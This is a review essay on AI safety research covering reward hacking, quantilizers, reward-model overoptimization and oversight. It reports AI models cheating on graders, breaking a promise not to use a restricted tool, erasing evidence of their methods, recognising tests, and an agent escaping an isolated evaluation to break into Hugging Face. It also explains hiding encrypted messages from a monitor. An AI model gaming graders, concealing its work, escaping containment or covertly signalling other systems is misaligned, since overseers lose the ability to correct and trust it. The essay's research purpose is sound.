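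This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about tuning the penalty, but only for harm that people can tolerate a few times. The guarantee covers the average over a long run, and λ rises after the damage is done. An agent could meet a 5% target and still delete a company's only copy of its records. The guarantee also depends on the agent becoming safe once it always chooses the default action, so it doesn't help when the default itself does harm, as it would in the car on the highway.

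## Reward hacking and goals about the world instead of the sensors

A robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room still delivers the box. In reward hacking, the robot finds another way to earn its reward and may never move the box. Amodei and colleagues thought that cases of reward hacking had general causes that researchers could study, and were not just mistakes by whoever wrote each objective. MIRI went further and suggested that they had a single cause, which a different kind of goal would remove.

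### Six sources

Theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent experiences its reward directly. In practice, a designer who wants a clean office has to rely on what the robot's camera shows, which is why the cleaning robot could earn its reward with its eyes closed. Amodei and colleagues call this a partially observed goal. They add that a reward based on observations need not be hackable in principle, because for any goal about the world, some function of the agent's observations and actions is equivalent to it. Such a function might keep counting dirt the robot saw before it closed its eyes. But it often depends on too much history to be usable.

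Complicated systems contain more bugs, and some of those bugs affect the reward. For example, players can run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario, and an agent that did so could presumably give itself any score.

Abstract rewards depend on a concept that a neural network has learned, such as whether a room looks tidy. Neural networks make confident mistakes on some unusual inputs, and an agent seeking the highest score may find such an input. For example, it might discover a pattern on the carpet that the network scores higher than any tidy room.

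Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A cleaning robot may use more bleach when it cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Feedback loops are a special case in which the measure reinforces itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, and an advertisement that had one brief burst of clicks can stay on top permanently.

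Amodei and colleagues call the last source of reward hacking environmental embedding. Some physical thing has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action can interfere with it. For example, a program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. This is usually called wireheading, and they expected it to be particularly hard to prevent. They worried most about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

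### Ten partial remedies

Several remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* protect the system that produces the reward. Engineers can test or formally verify the code and isolate the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox. They can also train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, which prevents the agent from altering the function but also stops the function from learning more about what people want. Several rewards may be harder to fool than one, although some bad behaviour will fool them all. Training a learned reward on inputs designed to fool it can make it more robust. Capping the reward removes the incentive to pursue an unlikely plan with an enormous payoff, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still earn the maximum by closing its eyes.

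Other remedies change what the agent knows or wants. Adversarial blinding would keep the agent from understanding how its reward arises. Variable indifference would give it no motive to influence particular things, such as its own reward function or the opinions of the people around it. The designer could also make the reward function an agent, which would look for situations that the first agent rates highly and a person rates low. This checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks.

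Model lookahead is for agents that plan with a model of the world. The designer bases the reward on the futures the agent predicts, so the original reward function can penalise a plan to replace it before the agent carries it out. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict. Trip wires are weaknesses that the designer plants deliberately. They only reveal that an agent is willing to cheat, and a capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

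"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments based on the delusion box, a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. Researchers could attach one to any learning environment, but Amodei and colleagues preferred environments where agents can distort their perceptions without an added device. In a rich enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might learn to alter the light around itself. A successful learning method would do the task without altering the light.

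### MIRI's sandwich

Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room. People place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings as good or bad, and someone presses a button whenever there is food. This data fits the goal of providing food and the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person equally well. Better sensors would make the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would work for highly capable systems. They want a system that would give a low rating to fooling every sensor at once, even if it knew how.

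Theorists had already described ideal agents that learn a utility function, which scores each state of the world, instead of treating part of their sensory input as reward. Somebody still has to specify what a state of the world is, which utility functions are initially plausible, and how observations should change that plausibility. Everitt and Hutter had made progress on the last problem by having the agent use its reward as evidence about the utility function. Taylor and colleagues' sketch is mostly about how to represent states.

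The system first learns a model of the world. Someone then puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the state that the system believes the world to be in at that moment becomes the goal state, G. A function φ reduces each state S to a short list of numbers, its features. The utility of a state is:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The utility of S is minus the squared distance between its features and those of G, so it is at most 0 and falls as the features of S move away from the goal's. The proposal therefore depends on finding a φ that puts fake sandwiches far from real ones.

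Let A be a state in which the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensors give the same readings in both states. But if the system moved the camera, it would see a sheet of paper in B and still see a sandwich in A. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a state's features make it easy to predict future observations, whatever the system does next. A and B lead to different predictions, so they should have different features. Suppose there is only one feature, with a value of 0 in G and A and 5 in B. Then U(A) is 0 and U(B) is −25, so the system prefers the real sandwich.

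This test fails if the system simulates the world. In state C, the system has replaced its camera and scale with a delusion box, which is programmed to supply exactly the observations that would follow from A, including those from moving the camera. C and A therefore lead to the same predictions, so the feature may be 0 in C as well. The system would then treat the simulated sandwich as equivalent to a real one. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that nobody would expect a system to build a virtual world to avoid making a sandwich, but doing so might be easier than completing a very difficult task.

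Their suggested repair takes the past into account. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still back out and see an empty table. The predictions at that moment differ from those in A, so suppose the feature is 5 then. For the feature to be 0 in C, it would have to drop from 5 to 0 in one step. The designer could rule out such jumps by requiring φ to use slow features, which change only gradually. With a limit of 1 per step, the feature in C is at least 4, so U(C) is at most −16 and the real sandwich again scores higher.

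Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring but had not formalised or tested it. One difficulty is that limiting the change at each step doesn't limit the total change. After five steps inside the simulation, the feature could have drifted down to 0, unless φ somehow kept a permanent record of how the system got there. When a real sandwich arrives, what the system can expect to observe also changes, perhaps suddenly. The limit would have to be loose enough to allow a delivery and tight enough to exclude the delusion box, and nothing in the sketch guarantees that such a value exists.

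### Bleach and tiny screwdrivers

Even a complete solution to the problem of specifying goals about the world would not obviously support Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that all reward hacking comes from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. The amount of bleach a robot uses is a fact about the world, but a robot with the goal of using more bleach will still pour it down the drain, even when every sensor works properly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives another example, in which a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes makes real messes and then cleans them up.

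The interesting version of the claim, that a goal about the world removes the problem because it no longer depends on the sensors, is false for bleach. A defender can fairly answer that using bleach was never a *suitable* goal, but that makes the claim much weaker. The claim is then only that reward hacking would not happen if the designer had specified the right goal, which is close to the definition of reward hacking.

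Taylor and colleagues effectively recognise this elsewhere in their agenda. In the section on conservative concepts, they describe a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, then makes extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap. They assume for simplicity that the system has a detailed three-dimensional scan of every object, and note in a footnote that the problem of environmental goals arises if its observations are incomplete. So the system can observe the objects perfectly and still satisfy the letter of its goal by making something nobody wanted. In its blog post on the agenda, MIRI more modestly called environmental goals one strategy for avoiding reward hacking.

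Environmental goals address some causes of reward hacking but not all of them. They directly address partially observed goals and much of environmental embedding, because a system whose goal is to get a sandwich gains nothing by altering the number meant to indicate one. Model lookahead relies on similar reasoning, since in both cases the agent judges a predicted future by its present standard. Environmental goals offer less protection against bugs and abstract rewards, because a computer still has to calculate φ and a learned φ can be wrong. They don't address Goodhart's law or feedback loops when the flawed measure is itself a fact about the world.

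### Cheating by language models

In 2016 most examples of reward hacking came from games, simulations and thought experiments. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program, called the grader, can score, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is only partial evidence of whether the code works, so a model can score well by skipping the hard tests.

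METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and another group, Palisade, had both seen leading models cheat. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports an independent test of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios, with another language model as judge. The scenarios included adaptations of Palisade's chess test and of METR's RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The results agreed with the earlier findings. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, and it often cheated even when told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7.

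The behaviour persisted in 2026. According to its progress report for March to June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two of the incidents. An Anthropic agent used a loophole after being told not to cheat. An internal OpenAI model ignored an order to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. Erasing evidence is more serious than skipping a test, because it hides the fault from the people who would correct it.

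Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a November 2025 study in which Anthropic trained language models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production environments. Models that discovered reward hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reported some of the same effect when training outside production environments. If this result is general, a loophole in a coding task is a safety problem even when exploiting it does no harm in that task.

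### Measuring whether a model works for the grader

A model that skips a test may have picked up a narrow habit, or it may be trying to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking. A model can reward hack without being a reward-seeker, for example by skipping hard tests out of habit. A reward-seeker will also behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes reward-seeking difficult to detect. As in the sandwich problem, the training data fit both "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards".

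Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, looked for cases in which the two goals would lead to different actions. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure, which they set out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is:

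grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

They used documents because a model may not believe a strange preference stated in its instructions, or may recognise it as a test. They had the grader disagree with another authority because a model that reads only about the grader's preferences might conclude that users share them.

The models came from different stages of one training run of o3, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

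The same method gave a more worrying result on honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
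| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the difference came mainly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. This is not very reassuring, since a developer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the model trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known dispositions. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less strongly.

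vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. It did not appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

### Why training might select for it

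The variety of the training tasks could explain part of the difference between models. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training episodes evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 episodes in which to earn reward and become established if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 episodes if there are 1,000 kinds. The habit of considering what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes, however many kinds there are. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety in training allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

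Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues hope measurements will let researchers compare and test them on a common basis.

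The basic mechanism has some experimental support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproduction. The experimenters rewarded a small language model's outputs according to their quality, and marked some outputs with a trait that correlated with quality but earned no reward itself. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the change. A trait absent from all outputs at the start could not spread.

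If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, that undermines a standard remedy for models that have learned the wrong lesson. Developers normally train such a model on a wider range of cases, so that following the wrong lesson no longer earns high reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker scores well on the new cases too.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent driven by a combination of the company's models escaped a supposedly isolated environment during an evaluation of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do, and the models had not developed political aims of their own.

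Whether the incident was reward hacking depends on why the agent broke out. If it did so to do better in the evaluation, the closest of the 2016 categories is "complicated systems", because a previously unknown software flaw gave the agent an option the designers had not intended.

### The 2016 categories and remedies today

Most of the other cases involve partially observed goals, where the tests don't cover everything the code should do or the supervisor doesn't see every tool the model uses. There are also cases involving abstract rewards. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of a learned reward model and to conceal that it was doing so.

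Reward-seeking doesn't fit any of Amodei and colleagues' six categories, which classify flaws in the objective. A model learns to seek reward, and can do so even when the grader has no flaw to exploit. Reward-seeking is closer to Taylor and colleagues' worry about what a system is really aiming at, although they expected the system to aim at its sensors, not at an idea of what its judge prefers.

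Some of the 2016 remedies are in use. Isolation is standard in evaluations of dangerous abilities, though it failed in July. Anthropic now uses something close to a trip wire, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so a model can succeed only by breaking the rules. It added the exercise after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, having acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. The 2016 warning that a model might recognize a trip wire and avoid it applies here too. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between the grader's preferred style and the user's. It took the choice to be a test and submitted the user's.

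Blinding, or hiding the grader from the model, looks less promising than it did, because the model can still imagine a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check.

Developers can also have an automated monitor read a model's reasoning, which was not possible in 2016 because agents did not reason in words. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the written reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. The method is weaker when a model can cheat without writing anything down. Anthropic has also looked for awareness of graders in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

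In inoculation prompting, another recent method, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that using it doesn't teach the model to defy them. The method reduces the wider misbehaviour but doesn't eliminate it.

These measures make the grader harder to fool, or make it easier to notice when a model has fooled it, but none of them gives a model a goal about the state of the world in MIRI's sense. A grader that runs more tests is a better sensor, and Taylor and colleagues expected better sensors to stop being enough once systems became sufficiently capable.

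## Mild optimization and limits on how hard a system tries

A flawed objective usually does more harm the harder a system pursues it. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only as hard as needed to achieve it reasonably well. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that many systems in 2016 were already mild optimizers, but only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder.

An impact measure limits how much a system changes the world, whereas mild optimization limits how much effort it puts into a task. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system, penalized for side effects, that uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it while it works. This plan is extreme even though its measured impact may be tiny. A mild optimizer might have a large impact, for example by building a million houses if that was the task.

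The closest idea in Concrete Problems is a cap on total reward. A cap removes the reason to make more paperclips than the task requires, but the system still has a reason to make success more certain. Suppose a system can earn at most 1 point, for making 1,000 paperclips. An ordinary plan has a 99.9% chance of success, so its expected reward is 0.999. Taking over every nearby factory as backup raises the chance to 99.9999% and the expected reward to 0.999999. A system that maximises expected reward will choose the second plan for a gain of about a thousandth of a point.

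### Why "good enough" is not enough

An obvious fix is to have the system accept any plan that meets a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and Bostrom suggested it for AI. With a threshold of 99.9%, the system could accept the ordinary plan.

A satisficing system could also accept an extreme plan. In Taylor and colleagues' example, a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That plan meets the requirement, so the system stops looking and carries it out. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. Satisficing works if the system happens to find easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will.

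MIRI described a second objection in 2015. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because delegating the task to a system that tries as hard as possible is a very good way to meet a threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the MIRI agenda, had already proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It needs a distribution γ over actions that the designer trusts, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well it expects each one to serve its goal. It keeps the best actions until their combined probability under γ reaches q, then picks one of them at random, in proportion to γ:

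Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise

(An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability.) When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions γ might have produced.

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the goal leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Nobody has to know what c is. The expected harm under γ is C, the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all actions. Since no action is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under γ:

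expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = C/q

If C is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. For example, suppose γ chooses evenly among 100,000 plans, of which 100 are catastrophes with a harm of 1 each. The quantilizer chooses evenly among the best 1,000 plans. In the worst case, those include all 100 catastrophes, and it picks a catastrophe with probability 100/1,000, or 0.1. If the catastrophes rank no better than other plans, only about one is among the 1,000, and the risk stays near 0.001. A maximizer would certainly cause a catastrophe if one ranked first.

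A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is far too high for most purposes, so the bound is useful only if γ is already very safe. But no other rule with the same guarantee does better at the task. All the unknown harm could come from a single action, so a rule that keeps the bound whatever c is can never make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Within that limit, the best rule raises the probability of the highest-ranked actions as far as it can, as a quantilizer does. The same limit helps with the second objection to satisficing, because if people very rarely build maximizers, a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely build one either.

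Taylor and colleagues considered the choice of γ the main problem. A random action from its best 1% must be likely to solve the task, and a random action from the whole distribution must be safe. Human behaviour may satisfy both conditions for ordinary jobs. But if only one human plan in a million would cure Parkinson's disease, q must be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the harm of a typical human plan.

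MIRI mentions two further weaknesses. Quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because the allowed increase in probability multiplies with each action. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer can make one action 8 times as likely, a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten more than a billion times as likely. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The harm in γ may then be large but balanced by equally large benefits, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm without keeping the benefits.

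### Games with loopholes

Taylor and colleagues proposed testing mild optimization in a series of Atari-style games with glitches that a clever sequence of actions could exploit. A good method would score highly without using the glitches.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, came close to building this test. One of Carey's three environments was the Atari game Video Pinball, in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The agent received only the game's score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for time spent on the trick. In the other two, Carey replaced the usual reward with a poor substitute. A car meant to drive to a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, and a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward.

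The reinforcement learners exploited all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey's quantilizers, which learned by copying the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts, had better true scores than the reinforcement learners in every environment. Compared with copying all the human attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments.

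This is a modest result for quantilization, especially because pinball was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee requires an upper limit on how far the stated reward can underrate an action, and Carey proved that without one, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. In practice the quantilizers also had to learn from a sample of human play and could copy it only approximately. With 380 recorded pinball games, for example, the best 1% is only about four games.

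In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and others had studied a related agent mathematically. It explores until it has visited every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. Suppose 200 states are truly good and 10 bad ones falsely show the maximum reward. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in one of the 10, but the randomising agent does so less than 5% of the time. When few states give false readings, its average loss is close to zero, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner can lose nearly all the true reward.

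### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Language models let researchers measure the effect of optimising too hard in a much larger setting. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Schulman also co-wrote Concrete Problems.

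Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. They did this with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is chosen.

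They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

This is the average, over the new model's answers y, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

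best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. On a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 (numbers chosen for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that point, more optimisation makes the answers worse, and at d = 4 the gain is gone. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice the decline.

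Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to find the proxy's flaws sooner, but Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes.

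Their sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" give an idea of what the scores mean:

| Answers to choose from | The proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
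| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The last row also shows a limit of the experiment, because the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The curves measure departure from the gold model's ratings, and any difference between those ratings and real people's preferences is additional error. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

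The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and others studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted their results well.

### Staying close to the starting model

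Developers who train models on human feedback commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the known solution to this problem, in which the probability of each answer y with reward r(y) is proportional to:

π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/λ )

If one answer scores λ points more than another, training multiplies its relative probability by e, or about 2.7. Like a quantilizer, the trained model starts from a trusted distribution and shifts it towards high scores. But a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become, while the penalty limits only an average over all answers. For example, a model can raise the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a hundred with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the trusted distribution.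 A quantilizer with the same divergence could not make any answer more than 9% more likely.

Best-of-n sampling is closer to a quantilizer. The chosen answer is one of the n samples, so no answer can become more than n times as likely, and the expected harm is at most nC. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same guarantee. The two methods differ, because the best of 16 answers falls outside the top sixteenth of the distribution about 36% of the time. The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 16 is about 1.84 nats, compared with 2.77 for the quantilizer.

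The difference matters most when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the share of the starting model's answers that score above t is 1/t², and that the very high scores are all mistakes. The model can then do the following:

| Share of answers moved | Score of those answers | Their original frequency | Rise in average score | KL |
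|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 100 | 0.13 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in a trillion | about 1,000 | 0.02 nats |

The average score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no fixed λ prevents this. Almost all the answers stay as they were, and the few that change are worthless, so the model has not improved. If the scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving one answer in a hundred to a score of 10 raises the average by only 0.1 and adds about 0.48 nats of divergence. The penalty works in that case because extreme scores are so rare that reaching them adds a lot of divergence.

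Gao and colleagues proved a related result. If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, and are either normally distributed or small and bounded, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy is real. But the gold scores they measured fell, so at least one of these assumptions must have been wrong. They mainly blamed answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Their experiments don't establish whether the errors had heavy tails.

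They also found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. Its effect was like stopping the training early, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. Taylor and colleagues had given early stopping as one example of ad hoc mild optimization.

### How much optimisation is safe

If optimisation helps up to a point and then hurts, a developer needs to know where that point is. Aouad and colleagues relate it to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to each prompt, and people have compared M pairs of answers. With a divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting model satisfies:

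gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two terms correspond to two limits. A small K stops the model from moving far enough towards good answers. With a small M, the data cover few answers, at most 2M, and a model can't reliably pick out good answers that nobody has compared with anything. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases log M by half and the achievable gain by only about 22%.

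Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two formulas was right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. The evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

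Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument for limits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes, and compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will do all it can to reach states that may look nothing like the present world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

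Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent reaches catastrophic outcomes unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. This supports MIRI's concern about maximizers, but the remedy differs from what Taylor and colleagues hoped for, which was a capable system that would finish its task quickly and with little waste, rather than just a less intelligent one.

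### What the later papers cite

The methods in use seem to have developed mostly independently of the MIRI agenda. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper once, among approaches to reducing over-optimization, but don't cite either of the 2016 lists. They take the divergence formula for best-of-n from a 2020 paper on summarization by Nisan Stiennon and others, including Amodei and Christiano, who also co-wrote Concrete Problems. Aouad and colleagues build on Gao's work and cite neither quantilizers nor the two lists. The methods are therefore connected to Concrete Problems by shared authors rather than by its proposal to cap rewards.

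Quantilization led directly to some later work. Carey cites the quantilizer paper, though not the agenda that proposed games with glitches, and notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world. The *Quantilization* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where Taylor developed some of these ideas, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Taylor's paper gave the idea a precise form and a guarantee before most of this work, but engineers would probably have sampled several answers and kept the best anyway, because the method is so simple.

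## Scalable oversight and informed oversight

The scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems" is hard because good judgements take a lot of time or effort. Informed oversight, the MIRI agenda's counterpart, can be hard even when judgements take little of either, because the system might mislead the overseer. Taylor and colleagues called the two problems related but slightly different.

If a proper inspection of the cleaning robot's work takes three hours, inspecting 10,000 training episodes would take about 15 years of full-time work. The designer therefore has to train the robot on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the owner looks happy on entering the room. A designer with enough money could solve the problem by hiring inspectors instead.

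Money helps less with the system that writes novels. It could reword an existing book just enough to defeat a text search. A person comparing the two books would notice, but they would first have to find the original. Taylor and colleagues assumed that this person was more intelligent than the system, but argued that this isn't enough because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

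Their other example is less realistic but clearer. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't using them to send messages to system C. A can hide a message in the lowest-order bits of a picture, which would be random if A were only drawing cats. If A encrypts the message with C's public key, the message looks random too, so B can't detect it without C's private key, even if B is more intelligent than A and inspects every picture.

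### Rewards on a few episodes

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as the main remedy. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the designer evaluates it on all of them. The designer can pick that fraction at random or let the agent ask for the rewards that would teach it most. If the agent sees its reward in 100 episodes out of 1,000, an ordinary learner would ignore the other 900 and learn slowly. The aim is for the agent to learn almost as quickly as if it had seen its reward in all 1,000.

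The agent can train a reward predictor on the 100 episodes whose rewards it knows and use it to estimate the rewards for the other 900, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. It can also use the 900 episodes to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, which doesn't require knowing their rewards.

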